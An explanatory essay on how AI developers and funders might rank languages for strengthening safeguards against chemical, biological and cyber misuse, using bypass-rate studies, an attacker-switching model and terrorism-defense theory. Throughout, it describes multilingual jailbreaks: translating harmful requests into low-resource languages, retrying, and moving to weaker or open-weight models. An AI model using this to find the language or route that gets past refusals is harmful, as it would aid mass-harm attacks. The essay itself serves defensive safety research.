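# Choosing which languages to harden first against catastrophic misuse of AI

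## What hardening a language means and why someone has to choose

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use safeguards to try to make them refuse dangerous requests. These safeguards work better in some languages than in others. Hardening a language means strengthening a model's safeguards in that language through further training, better filters, closer monitoring or more testing. This takes money and the time of people who are hard to find, so whoever pays for the work has to decide which languages to harden first.

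The most serious kind of misuse is catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, chiefly with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or through advanced cyberattacks. Using a chatbot to help knock out a country's power grid would qualify, but using one to write fake delivery notices for a scam would not. Current models are capable enough to make catastrophic misuse a practical concern. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra and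 Fable 5.1 both went on general release with safeguards, so preventing catastrophic misuse depends a good deal on how well those safeguards work.

### The layers of protection

Because no single safeguard is reliable, developers combine several, a practice the *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls defense in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is little evidence on whether safeguards work across the varied ways people use AI in practice. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the AI governance research group GovAI, lists five current practices, from filtering the training data to testing before release. The language being used affects each of these safeguards differently.

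Developers can start protecting a model before they train it, by removing documents on, say, weapons development from its training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with text related to biological threats. Documents containing two or fewer terms from a blocklist, about 92% of the main training set, passed without further checks, and only the rest were inspected more closely. A list of English terms would presumably miss a Russian or Urdu document on the same subject. Some developers already filter unevenly across languages. According to *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), the makers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, filtered its training text for toxicity in nine languages and did not filter text in low-resource languages. That filter targeted abusive content, so it isn't direct evidence about weapons knowledge. Filters at this stage need to work in the languages of the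 documents, whatever language the user later types in, because a model that learned a fact from Russian text may well repeat it in English. If the model never learns the fact, it cannot state it in any language.

The next step is refusal training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the usual methods in its report on frontier mitigations. Developers show the model examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, then reward the answers that people prefer, or that other AI systems prefer when they grade against written principles. This training changes how the model behaves without removing what it knows. The Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that safety training rarely happens outside English, and where it does, it reaches a handful of languages with plenty of text. In *LLM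 Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that what a model learns about safety in English does not carry over reliably to other languages. Developers can't simply make the model refuse more in every language, because this may cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as ordinary medical questions.

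A classifier works separately from the model's own judgment. It reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks or flags what looks dangerous. Some classifiers are themselves language models, and one that learned mostly from English can miss dangerous content in other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites recent work in which English-centered classifiers became much less accurate on requests in African languages. Another kind of classifier, the probe, needs less compute and reads the model's internal activity as the model runs. A probe's accuracy may still depend on the language of the request, even though the underlying idea is the same. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models represent physical harms less consistently across languages than they represent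 abstract concepts, which is a concern for detecting requests about weapons.

Account monitoring focuses on the customer more than the conversation. The Frontier Model Forum lists warning signs such as access from unexpected places and suspicious patterns of automated calls to the model. A developer can also verify identities and reserve some abilities for vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1, or make the model stricter with users it has flagged as high risk, as OpenAI does with Astra. Most of these signals can be checked without reading the text, so this layer should depend least on language. But a human reviewer who opens a flagged conversation in Tigrinya still has to understand it, and if a classifier that is weak in Tigrinya was supposed to raise the flag, the conversation may never reach the reviewer.

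Testing before release helps the developer find where the other layers fail, but only in the languages the testers chose, and it blocks nothing by itself. Anthropic sent its model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time on its own, and 99.53% of the time with the standing instructions Anthropic adds in its consumer app. These figures pool the seven languages, so they could conceal a lower rate in one of them. They also leave out the extra safeguards that run in production. OpenAI likewise tests the model alone for resistance to attack, and says its classifiers make harmful answers much harder to get.

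This makes failures difficult to diagnose from outside. The Frontier Model Forum says that when a model misbehaves in some language, it remains unclear whether the model, the classifiers around it or both are at fault, and it recommends testing the two separately. Developers need to know which is at fault because a weak classifier needs better examples in that language, while a weak model needs more training. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot force a classifier on people who run the model on their own machines, or monitor their accounts, so any hardening has to go into the data and the training.

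### What researchers measure

Most studies of safeguards report a bypass rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. If testers send 200 such requests and get ten harmful answers, the bypass rate is 5%. Papers often call it the attack success rate or the jailbreak success rate. A jailbreak is any trick that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's 94.67% is the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, so the bypass rate was a little over 5%.

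A bypass rate counts harmful answers but doesn't measure how much any of them would help someone cause harm. Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than its predecessor Claude Opus 5 on Anthropic's test, but most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs, which matter but will not kill thousands of people at once. For mass harm, a more useful measure is uplift, which is how much further a person gets with the model than with the other resources available to them. For someone learning to bake bread, a chatbot that recites the recipe printed on the flour packet gives no uplift, while one that works out from a photo of the failed loaf that the oven runs cold gives some. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to measure uplift for CBRN and cyber threats, and to start by establishing what resources, expertise, time and tools the person would have had anyway.

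A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training models, and such languages often have many speakers. Javanese has tens of millions, yet *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as an example of a language with only a tiny fraction of the text that English has in mC4, a large collection of web pages. The text available in such languages also tends to be of lower quality.

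*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave harmful answers to 79% of test requests in low-resource languages and to far fewer in better-resourced ones. Later results have been more mixed.

Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, and 22 of them failed most often in English. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores in English and across all four languages tested, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall. Joint testing by several governments, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found safeguards only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Other results look much more like those from 2023. Faruna's *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African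 languages, found that about half of harmful requests got through in those languages, compared with about a tenth in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* tested a small, older open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English but 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in five other languages.

These studies used different models, languages and requests, so nobody should average their results. But they do show that whoever chooses which languages to harden first cannot assume that the less text a language has, the weaker its safeguards are.

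### Why nobody can cover every language

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but most multilingual safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cover between 10 and 20 of them, according to the Frontier Model Forum. XSafety covers ten and LinguaSafe twelve. The 7,000 figure arguably overstates the problem, because models can barely hold a conversation in most of those languages. Even so, the training dataset mC4 alone contains text in 101 identified languages, at least five times as many as a typical benchmark covers. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite a survey of nearly 300 papers that found the language gap in safety research growing.

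Adding a language also requires skilled people as well as translation software. The joint government exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, needed partners from eight other jurisdictions to translate about 6,000 prompts into ten languages, and people still had to check the automated grading. That exercise covered five broad categories of harm. Answers about weapons are harder to grade because they require technical expertise as well as fluency. Someone grading an answer about microbiology in Bengali has to read Bengali like a native speaker and know enough microbiology to tell useful help from confident nonsense. Few people can do both, and the Frontier Model Forum lists training more of them among its priorities for future work.

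More money would only partly remove the need to choose. Export-control law may restrict who can handle the test questions, which is a problem when the most suitable reviewers live in another country. The questions can themselves be dangerous, and each additional translator or annotation service might leak them. Automated checks can cover many more languages cheaply, but the Forum advises validating an automated grader separately in each language before relying on it, which again requires people who know the language.

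### Who chooses, and on what grounds

Developers and funders both face this shortage. A developer divides the staff, training runs and testing time for its safety work among languages. Anthropic's seven test languages are the result of one such decision. A funder divides grants. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, set up a Challenge Fund that offers academics and non-profits grants of up to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security. A grant of that size could pay for a test set or some months of expert reviewers' time, but only the company that owns a closed model can retrain it.

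Either of them could rank languages on four grounds. The most direct is where threat actors operate, meaning any people, groups or state bodies that try to use a model for serious harm. If most of them work in a few languages, those languages should come first. A second ground is where safeguards fail most, on the theory that a weakness is a problem even if nobody has exploited it yet. A third is the number of speakers, since more speakers usually means more users for a fix to protect.

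The remaining ground is fairness, meaning that people should get the same protection whatever language they speak. It can favor a language with 50,000 speakers that would never make a list based on numbers. *LSR* makes the case for fairness by pointing out that companies are building AI models into health care, legal work and government in Nigeria, Ghana, Senegal and their neighbors, where the safeguards may be much weaker than the English figures suggest. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a model that, in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. That kind of harm falls on the language's speakers, whereas a biological attack could harm anyone, whatever language the attacker used to plan it.

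The Frontier Model Forum would weigh several of these considerations, along with the variety of language families and scripts, and sort languages into tiers that get different depths of work. That is sensible, but it leaves open how much each consideration should count, which affects the order of the list. Javanese has many speakers and little text, and Zhang and colleagues found that GPT models often failed most in either Javanese or Swahili. Javanese would therefore rank high on number of speakers, fairness and, for at least one family of models, failure rates. But this doesn't show that anyone planning an attack would use it. A developer who cares only about mass harm could reasonably put Javanese behind a language with stronger safeguards and known attackers, unless those attackers would switch to Javanese if they found it worked better.

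## Deciding which attackers the list is meant to stop

The priority of Javanese on a list meant to prevent mass harm depends on what attackers do after a model refuses them. Single-language attackers use only one language with the model, usually their own, while switchers use whichever language works best, with translation tools if needed. A weak safeguard in Javanese helps a single-language attacker only if that person writes Javanese, but it could help any switcher in the world.

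Researchers had switchers in mind early on. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* argued in 2023 that public translation tools had turned a problem for speakers of neglected languages into a risk for everyone. Its 79% bypass rate applies to switchers, because the researchers counted a request as successful if it got a harmful answer in any of four low-resource languages. The rates for the individual languages ranged from 16% to 53%.

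Most real attackers will probably fall somewhere between these two types. Someone who writes Chinese and English may choose between those two and never think of a third. An attacker who switches to a language they can't read has to trust a machine translation of technical instructions, and Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, concluded that poor translation limits how often attacks in low-resource languages succeed. Still, work that stops one type of attacker can be useless against the other.

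### What each language is worth to an attacker

Let p be a language's bypass rate, and let u be the uplift from a harmful answer in that language as a fraction of the uplift in English. If a harmful answer would save an attacker ten weeks of work in English and six weeks in Swahili, then u is 0.6 for Swahili. For English, u is 1 by definition. Multiplying p by u gives the expected uplift from one request, as a fraction of the uplift from a harmful answer in English. A single-language attacker gets the p×u of the one language they use, while a switcher gets the highest p×u of any language.

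The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a similar separation for rating jailbreaks. It would grade each jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The proposal resembles the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws.

Whether to multiply p by u depends on how the testers defined a harmful answer. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026), a study of several providers' models, counted an answer as harmful only if it was specific enough to act on. Its bypass rates therefore already include part of what u is meant to measure, so multiplying them by u would discount some languages twice.

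Now suppose that a share s of attackers switch, and that a share w of the single-language attackers use a given language. The average attacker then gets:

s × (highest p×u) + (1 − s) × (sum of w×p×u over all languages)

Hardening a language lowers its p. Every reduction helps against single-language attackers, in proportion to how many of them use that language. Switchers are hindered only by reductions in the language that currently has the highest p×u, and only until its p×u falls to the level of the next-highest language. They then switch to that language, and hardening the first one further has no effect on them.

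### An invented example

The numbers below are made up to show the arithmetic, and nobody should read them as estimates for any real model.

| Language | p | u | p×u | Share of single-language attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Chinese | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.057 | 35% |
| Swahili | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 4% |
| Zulu | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 1% |

Zulu has the highest bypass rate, but attackers who switch languages prefer Swahili because the model's answers are more useful in it. Suppose the developer has the resources for only one project, which would cut either Swahili's bypass rate from 0.20 to 0.05 or Chinese's from 0.06 to 0.03.

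The Swahili project removes three quarters of the harmful answers in Swahili, but switchers then move to Zulu, so their best option falls only from 0.12 to 0.10. The Chinese project does nothing against switchers, because they weren't using Chinese. Against single-language attackers, though, the Chinese project is the better choice. It takes 0.0285 away from each attacker who uses Chinese, and 35% of single-language attackers do. The Swahili project takes away 0.09, but from only 4% of them.

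This table gives the reduction in what the average attacker gets, for these two projects and three others:

| Project | If every attacker switches | If no attacker switches |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili, p from 0.20 to 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.0036 |
| Chinese, p from 0.06 to 0.03 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Zulu, p from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Swahili and Zulu together | 0.063 | 0.0044 |
| English, p from 0.05 to 0.025 | 0 | 0.0150 |

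For a mixed population in which a share s of attackers are switchers, the Swahili project gains 0.020s + 0.0036(1 − s) and the Chinese project gains 0.0100(1 − s). Swahili therefore comes first once switchers exceed about 24% of attackers. If the developer could also halve the English bypass rate for the same money, that would gain more than the Chinese project at any mix, and more than the Swahili project until switchers reached about 36% of attackers.

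Developers shouldn't score languages one at a time. Against switchers, repairing Zulu alone gains nothing and repairing Swahili alone gains 0.020, but repairing both gains 0.063 because switchers then have to fall back on Chinese. Scoring each language separately would put Zulu last and miss most of that benefit.

The Swahili project also does more than it needs to against switchers. Cutting p from 0.20 to about 0.17 brings Swahili level with Zulu, and the rest of the reduction helps only once someone has repaired Zulu too. A language stops being more attractive than English when its bypass rate falls to the English rate divided by u, which is about 0.083 for Swahili and 0.125 for Zulu.

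This is one place where a list based on catastrophic risk differs from one based on fairness. If most attackers switch languages, both lists might start with Swahili and Zulu. But a developer who cared only about attackers who switch could stop hardening Zulu while the model still gave harmful answers in it two and a half times as often as in English. Someone who wanted equal protection for Zulu speakers would continue until that gap closed.

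### Dangerous attackers and persistent ones

The 24% threshold assumes that all attackers are equally dangerous. If a switcher could do ten times as much damage as a single-language attacker with the same help from the model, the threshold would fall to about 3%. Organized groups seem more likely than lone individuals to try several languages, and also more likely to carry out an attack. But they may already have experts and so need the model less. Counting all attackers equally probably still understates the danger from switchers, by an amount that depends on which groups the developer is worried about.

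The example also assumes that each attacker asks only once. Suppose instead that they ask 20 times, that each attempt is independent, and that one harmful answer is enough. The chance of getting one is 64% in English, 71% in Chinese and about 99% in Swahili. Multiplying by u puts Chinese first at 0.67, followed by English at 0.64, Swahili at 0.59 and Zulu at 0.40. An attacker who can keep trying will therefore care less about the bypass rate, and more about the quality of the answer, than one who gets few attempts.

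Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. Zhang and colleagues put each request to the models ten times and found that the answers varied more in low-resource languages than in English. Asking again should therefore help an attacker more in Swahili than in English, which would narrow or close the gap. If a developer closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, attackers are closer to the one-attempt case, and weak languages stay attractive.

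### When attackers can simply use English

One objection to hardening other languages is that attackers can simply use English. In the model, this objection holds if English has the highest p×u, which requires that no other language's bypass rate be more than 1/u times the English rate. For a language with a u of 0.6, the limit is about 1.7 times the English rate. Swahili's bypass rate in the example is four times the English rate, so the objection fails there.

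The objection holds if English has the highest bypass rate and answers in other languages are no more useful. English had the highest bypass rate in more than a third of the model configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* found that most of the remaining risk was in English for the models and type of attack it covered. Answers in Hindi and Arabic tended to be less complete.

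The second condition probably holds for switchers, but it's less certain for single-language attackers, because uplift depends on what else a person can use. Someone who reads only Swahili has access to much less technical writing than someone who reads English, so a mediocre answer in Swahili might help them more than a good English answer helps an English reader.

Better English safeguards weaken the objection. If the developer in the example halved the English bypass rate, Swahili would become the better option once its own bypass rate exceeded about 0.042, down from 0.083. Models that write better Swahili would have the same effect by raising u. Because the objection may stop holding from one model to the next, a developer should check it again for each release.

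Even where the objection holds, it applies only to attackers who switch languages and those who already use English. It is not a reason to neglect Chinese if a third of single-language attackers use Chinese.

### Other ways to get the same help

Switchers can also bypass the language safeguards. Suppose the best way to do so is worth 0.09 on the same scale. Repairing Swahili and Zulu together then lowers the switchers' best option from 0.12 to 0.09. That gain is less than half the one in the table. If the bypass is worth 0.12 or more, the repairs gain nothing against anyone who knows about it.

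Attackers could also use an easy bypass that works in any language instead of switching to a poorly defended one. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that every frontier model AISI tested could still be jailbroken, though some took far more effort than others. A developer whose model has such a general weakness should fix it before hardening individual languages such as Swahili.

Another developer's model is a second alternative, and models differ greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber misuse. The estimates for four leading models range from $58 to more than $14,000. FAR.AI expects attackers to try several other models if one refuses them. If that's right, and a developer with strong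 safeguards hardens Swahili, attackers who would have switched to it may mostly go to a competitor instead. The gap between models hadn't closed by November 2026, when Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attack gets past the chemical weapons safeguards at 1.4% for one new model and 5.7% for another.

Open-weight models probably limit the gains most. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove their safeguards, which brings p close to 1. Terrorism researchers at CTC at West Point add that nobody can recall such a model after its release. In the example, an open-weight model with only 12% of the closed model's English uplift would match what a switcher gets in Swahili.

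That figure makes hardening look more futile than it is. The model treats getting a guaranteed 12% of the help as equal to a 12% chance of getting all of it, but partial help may be worth very little for a weapon that needs every step to work. The same caution applies to languages with a low u. Running a large open-weight model also takes hardware and some skill, which will deter some attackers.

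Hardening matters most for abilities that the best closed models have and open-weight models don't yet have, but that lead is short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. Its page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and Semafor reports an AISI estimate of four to seven. Repairing a language half a year after release may therefore be too late to make much difference against a capable switcher. Developers who want to stop switchers should make these repairs before release.

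### What research on terrorism defense adds

Economists and political scientists worked on a very similar problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the US government had to divide security money among cities, ports and other targets. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who spreads resources over several locations without knowing how the attacker values them. The attacker sees the defenses, then chooses a location by weighing the chance of success at each one against the value of hitting it. In this model, the defender sometimes does best by leaving a location undefended.

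Bier's summary of that research, also called *Choosing What to Protect* (2005), describes how US officials arranged to screen containers at the foreign ports that shipped 80% of the containers entering the country. The screening could help a lot if attackers kept using those ports, but might not help at all if they could move to the ports that shipped the other 20%. A developer who hardens the languages that 80% of users speak faces the same problem with attackers who can switch languages.

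Bier also considers what happens as the number of targets grows. If the defender can't tell a large number of targets apart, the chance of an attack on any one of them is too small to justify the cost of defending it. The defender then has to concentrate on a few likely targets or make attacks more costly in general, for instance through better intelligence.

*Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) comes closest to addressing the choice between the two attacker types. In its model, the attacker is strategic with probability q and otherwise attacks targets with fixed probabilities, whatever the defender does. A strategic attacker picks the target for which the probability of success multiplied by the target's value is highest. The expected loss has the same form as the formula above, with q in place of s and targets in place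 of languages.

They applied the model to 47 US urban areas with a budget of $675 million, and compared the losses from planning for the wrong type of attacker. In their main examples, planning for a strategic attacker led to lower losses than planning for a non-strategic one unless the attacker was at least 73% likely to be non-strategic, and in some examples this threshold was higher. It stayed above 58% when they varied the budget, although they acknowledge that it can fall below 50% in extreme cases.

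The invented language example gives a similar result. Picking Swahili over Chinese loses about 0.006 if no attackers switch, while picking Chinese over Swahili loses 0.020 if they all do. Different numbers could reverse this. Even so, a developer who doesn't know how many attackers switch has some reason to plan first for those who do, as long as those attackers have no easier way to get the same help.

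### Where languages differ from cities

If the government leaves Wyoming undefended and someone attacks it, people in Wyoming suffer. But languages are routes to the same information, so if a developer leaves Zulu undefended, the resulting attack could happen anywhere. The developer therefore can't dismiss a language because few people speak it, at least when the concern is attackers who switch languages.

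Because of this difference, Bier's result that a target can be "too secure" also doesn't apply to languages. Strong defenses at a minor target may push attackers toward a major one, so the defender can sometimes gain by weakening the minor target's defenses. This can happen because attackers and defenders may value targets differently. But a switcher wants the most useful answer, which is also what the developer fears, so lowering a language's bypass rate never improves the switcher's best option. Monitoring could be an exception. If a developer's reviewers read Chinese well and Zulu badly, driving attackers from Chinese to Zulu could make them harder to catch.

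Safety training in one language can also improve a model's behavior in another, which researchers call transfer. If the Swahili project also cut Zulu's bypass rate from 0.25 to 0.15, the switchers' best option would fall to 0.06, and the gain against them would triple. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) starts with a simpler setting, in which protecting one site does nothing for the others, but also analyzes border defense, which protects every site at once. Account monitoring and the removal of dangerous training data play a similar role for a language model, and both look better as more attackers switch languages.

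Bier's attacker can strike only one target, perhaps because the attack uses up all their resources. A switcher can try one language after another and choose a different one for each request. This is why the combined bypass rate from 2023 was so much higher than the rate for any single language. The p×u model doesn't account for switching, so it understates what a determined switcher can get. Hardening the weakest language may also achieve less than the model predicts, if many of the same requests also get through in other languages.

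The number of languages is less of a problem than the number of targets was for Bier, because many languages are ones in which models barely function. For those languages, u is close to zero and switchers have nothing to gain by using them. The list of languages worth using will grow as models improve.

Bier found that separate defenders spend too much in total, because each one counts it as a success when an attacker moves on to somebody else. Similarly, an AI developer that drives an attacker to a competitor's model may spare itself embarrassment without making anyone safer. A funder who cares about total risk should give credit only for attackers who end up with less help than before, and there will often be fewer of these than the developer reports.

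In Bier's model, defenders do better to announce their defenses, since this can steer attackers away from the most valuable targets. But the model assumes that attackers can already see how well each target is protected. Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) considers a defender who knows more than the attacker about where the weaknesses are. Spending heavily on a weak site protects it but may also reveal that it was weak. A developer who publishes a ranked list of languages to harden runs the same risk until the repairs are finished, particularly for the languages near the top.

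## Measuring how often safeguards fail in each language

To measure the bypass rate p, a developer translates a set of harmful requests, sends them to the model in each language and counts the harmful answers. The procedure is simple, but the count depends on many factors besides the safeguards, and many of them also vary by language.

### Why a raw bypass rate misleads

A model may have a low bypass rate in a language because it doesn't understand the requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared bypass rates in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Aya 101's rate was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension score in Yoruba was only 0.28, and the paper attributes the low rate to poor comprehension, not better safeguards. This protection may disappear if the next version of the model has learned more Yoruba.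 GPT-4o Mini's rate, by contrast, was 18% in English and 41% in Yoruba.

Bad translation can raise the measured failure rate as well as lower it. In one widely used test set, a slang term for starting a stolen car was translated into Bengali as a phrase about warming the car up. Models gave answers graded as unsafe 57% of the time, although the question had lost its harmful meaning.

Testers also disagree about what to count. Some report how often a model refuses, but a model can fail to refuse and still give the user nothing useful. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that a lower refusal rate in its own results is a reason to look at the answers, but doesn't by itself show that anyone got past the safeguards.

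Even with all of this controlled, a language has no single p, because p also depends on the model. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested several models on the same translated requests. In one test set, Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, even though Turkish has more digital text than Bengali. Another model refused unsafe requests about equally often in every language, but it refused only 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13% and 23.7% in the other languages. Since both models received the same translations, translation errors alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Developers therefore can't rely on published results for other models to identify the languages where their own model is weak.

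### Separating the language from the model and the request

Zhang and colleagues made the most careful attempt to separate these causes. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in 18 categories, each available in ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 61 configurations, each a model at a particular setting for how random its answers are. Trying every request ten times in each language on each configuration produced about 1.9 million answers. The configurations covered only 16 underlying models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and many of these models were the smaller and cheaper versions that each company sells.

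They analyzed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. If a pupil gets a question wrong, the pupil may be weak or the question may be hard. With enough pupils and enough questions, a statistician can estimate both. Here the pupils are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a correct answer is a safe one. The probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

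The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 50%. The other terms are:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| θ | How robust the model is in general |
| δ | How much more or less robust that model is in this language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the language makes requests in general |
| τ | How much harder this request is in this language than the other terms predict |
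| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition, so every other language is measured against English.

As an invented example, suppose a model has a θ of 3, a request has a β of 0.5, and α is 1. In English the bracket is 2.5, so the model answers safely 92% of the time and the bypass rate is about 8%. Suppose that in Javanese the model is slightly less robust (δ = −0.3) and requests are slightly harder in general (γ = 0.2). The bracket falls to 2.0 and the bypass rate rises to 12%. If this particular request is also unusually hard in Javanese (τ = 1), the bracket falls to 1.0 and the bypass rate reaches 27%. Most of the increase comes from τ, but a developer who saw only the 27% might retrain the model on Javanese in general when the problem was a few subjects or a few mistranslated requests.

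The data alone can't show how much of a difference between languages comes from γ and how much from τ. If every request is harder in Javanese, that could be one large language effect or 315 separate request effects. To fix the scale, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 requests whose difficulty changed least between languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. They tested this method on simulated data with known answers. It worked well when some requests became harder and others easier. When half became harder and none became easier, it did worse than choosing 40 requests at random. The split between γ and τ is therefore least reliable when safeguards weaken across a wide range of requests at once, which is the case that should worry developers most.

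Knowing which term caused a failure matters less for ranking languages, because p combines all the terms and an attacker can exploit a failure whatever its cause. The separate terms are useful afterwards, for choosing a repair and finding faults in the test.

### Where the failures were

Bypass rates for the 61 configurations ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%, a far larger difference between models than most people would expect between languages. Of these configurations, 22 did worse in English than in any other language tested: all 16 versions of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five versions of Claude. The share is about the same if each underlying model is counted once, at six of 16.

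Grok failed on 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Its versions that answer without first reasoning at length failed much more often, at 35.4% and 18.8%. To check whether Grok failed less often in some languages because it didn't understand them, Zhang and colleagues had another model mark the answers where Grok hadn't understood the language. It marked about 4% of the Javanese answers. Removing these raised Grok's Javanese failure rate from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the English rate, so Grok did refuse more often in languages with less text.

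English also had the highest bypass rate of the ten languages when averaged across all configurations. This is probably due in large part to Grok, which supplied more than a quarter of the configurations and had by far the highest rates. The average doesn't describe the GPT models, for which Swahili or Javanese was often worst, so a developer who relied on it might wrongly conclude that English needed the most work.

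The reversal only partly held up on a second test set, XSafety. English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations in that group. XSafety uses different requests, six different languages and only one answer per request, any of which might explain the change. A ranking from one test set is weak evidence if changing the test set can alter which language is a model's worst.

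The request-specific gaps are closer to what people feared about low-resource languages. After allowing for the general effect of the language, 44% of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. These figures exclude the 40 requests used to fix the scale. The largest gaps were more often in requests about theft, property crime and weapons than in those about discrimination or self-harm.

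That last result is relevant because a list based on catastrophic risk is about weapons, but MultiJail's weapons requests are general and don't test for the technical help a weapons program would need. Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others, which suggests that a broad test set also gives some information about how models handle weapons requests. The evidence for this pattern was strong on MultiJail and borderline on XSafety. I expect the link to be weaker where a developer runs a separate classifier for biological or chemical requests, since the classifier may fail in different languages than the model does.

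Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the request-specific gaps. Native speakers rated 945 translated requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found problems with 11% of them, which is a lot for a set whose makers describe it as natively translated. Most of these problems had little effect on the models' responses, but six of the 50 largest gaps involved severe mistranslations, including the one about the car.

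When Zhang and colleagues hid all the data for one language, their model could still predict quite well which requests would fail on which AI models in that language. It scored 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such predictions could help a developer who can't test many languages choose which requests to try first in a new one. But the score only measures how well their model ranks pairs of requests and AI models within the hidden language. It doesn't show that anyone can predict how weak safeguards are in that language overall, which is the number needed for the list.

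### Testing 79 languages

Testing ten languages is not enough for a developer worried about attackers who switch languages. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For requests that a model answered safely in English, Migone measured how often the same request got an unsafe answer in translation. Averaged over languages, the rate ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst.

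These rates are much higher than those in MultiJail, and part of the reason may be how the study counts failures. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and to 30 of them in Swahili. If all 20 requests that fail in English also fail in Swahili, then 10 of the 80 that were safe in English fail in Swahili, or 12.5%. If none of the 20 do, then 30 of those 80 fail in Swahili, or 37.5%. The raw gap is ten points in both cases, but the second is much worse because an attacker who is refused in English is far more likely to get an answer by switching to Swahili.

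This measure suits the switching attacker but not the single-language attacker, who never tried English and faces the ordinary p. It also can't detect a model like Grok, because the measure drops every request that failed in English. Another problem is that it can count random failures as effects of language. If a model answers each request harmfully one time in five, at random, in every language, testers who ask once in English and once in Swahili will find that 20% of the requests that were safe in English "bypass" the safeguards in Swahili, though the model is equally safe in both. Testers can check for this by asking again in English and counting how many of those requests fail on the second attempt. Only the excess over that figure is due to the language.

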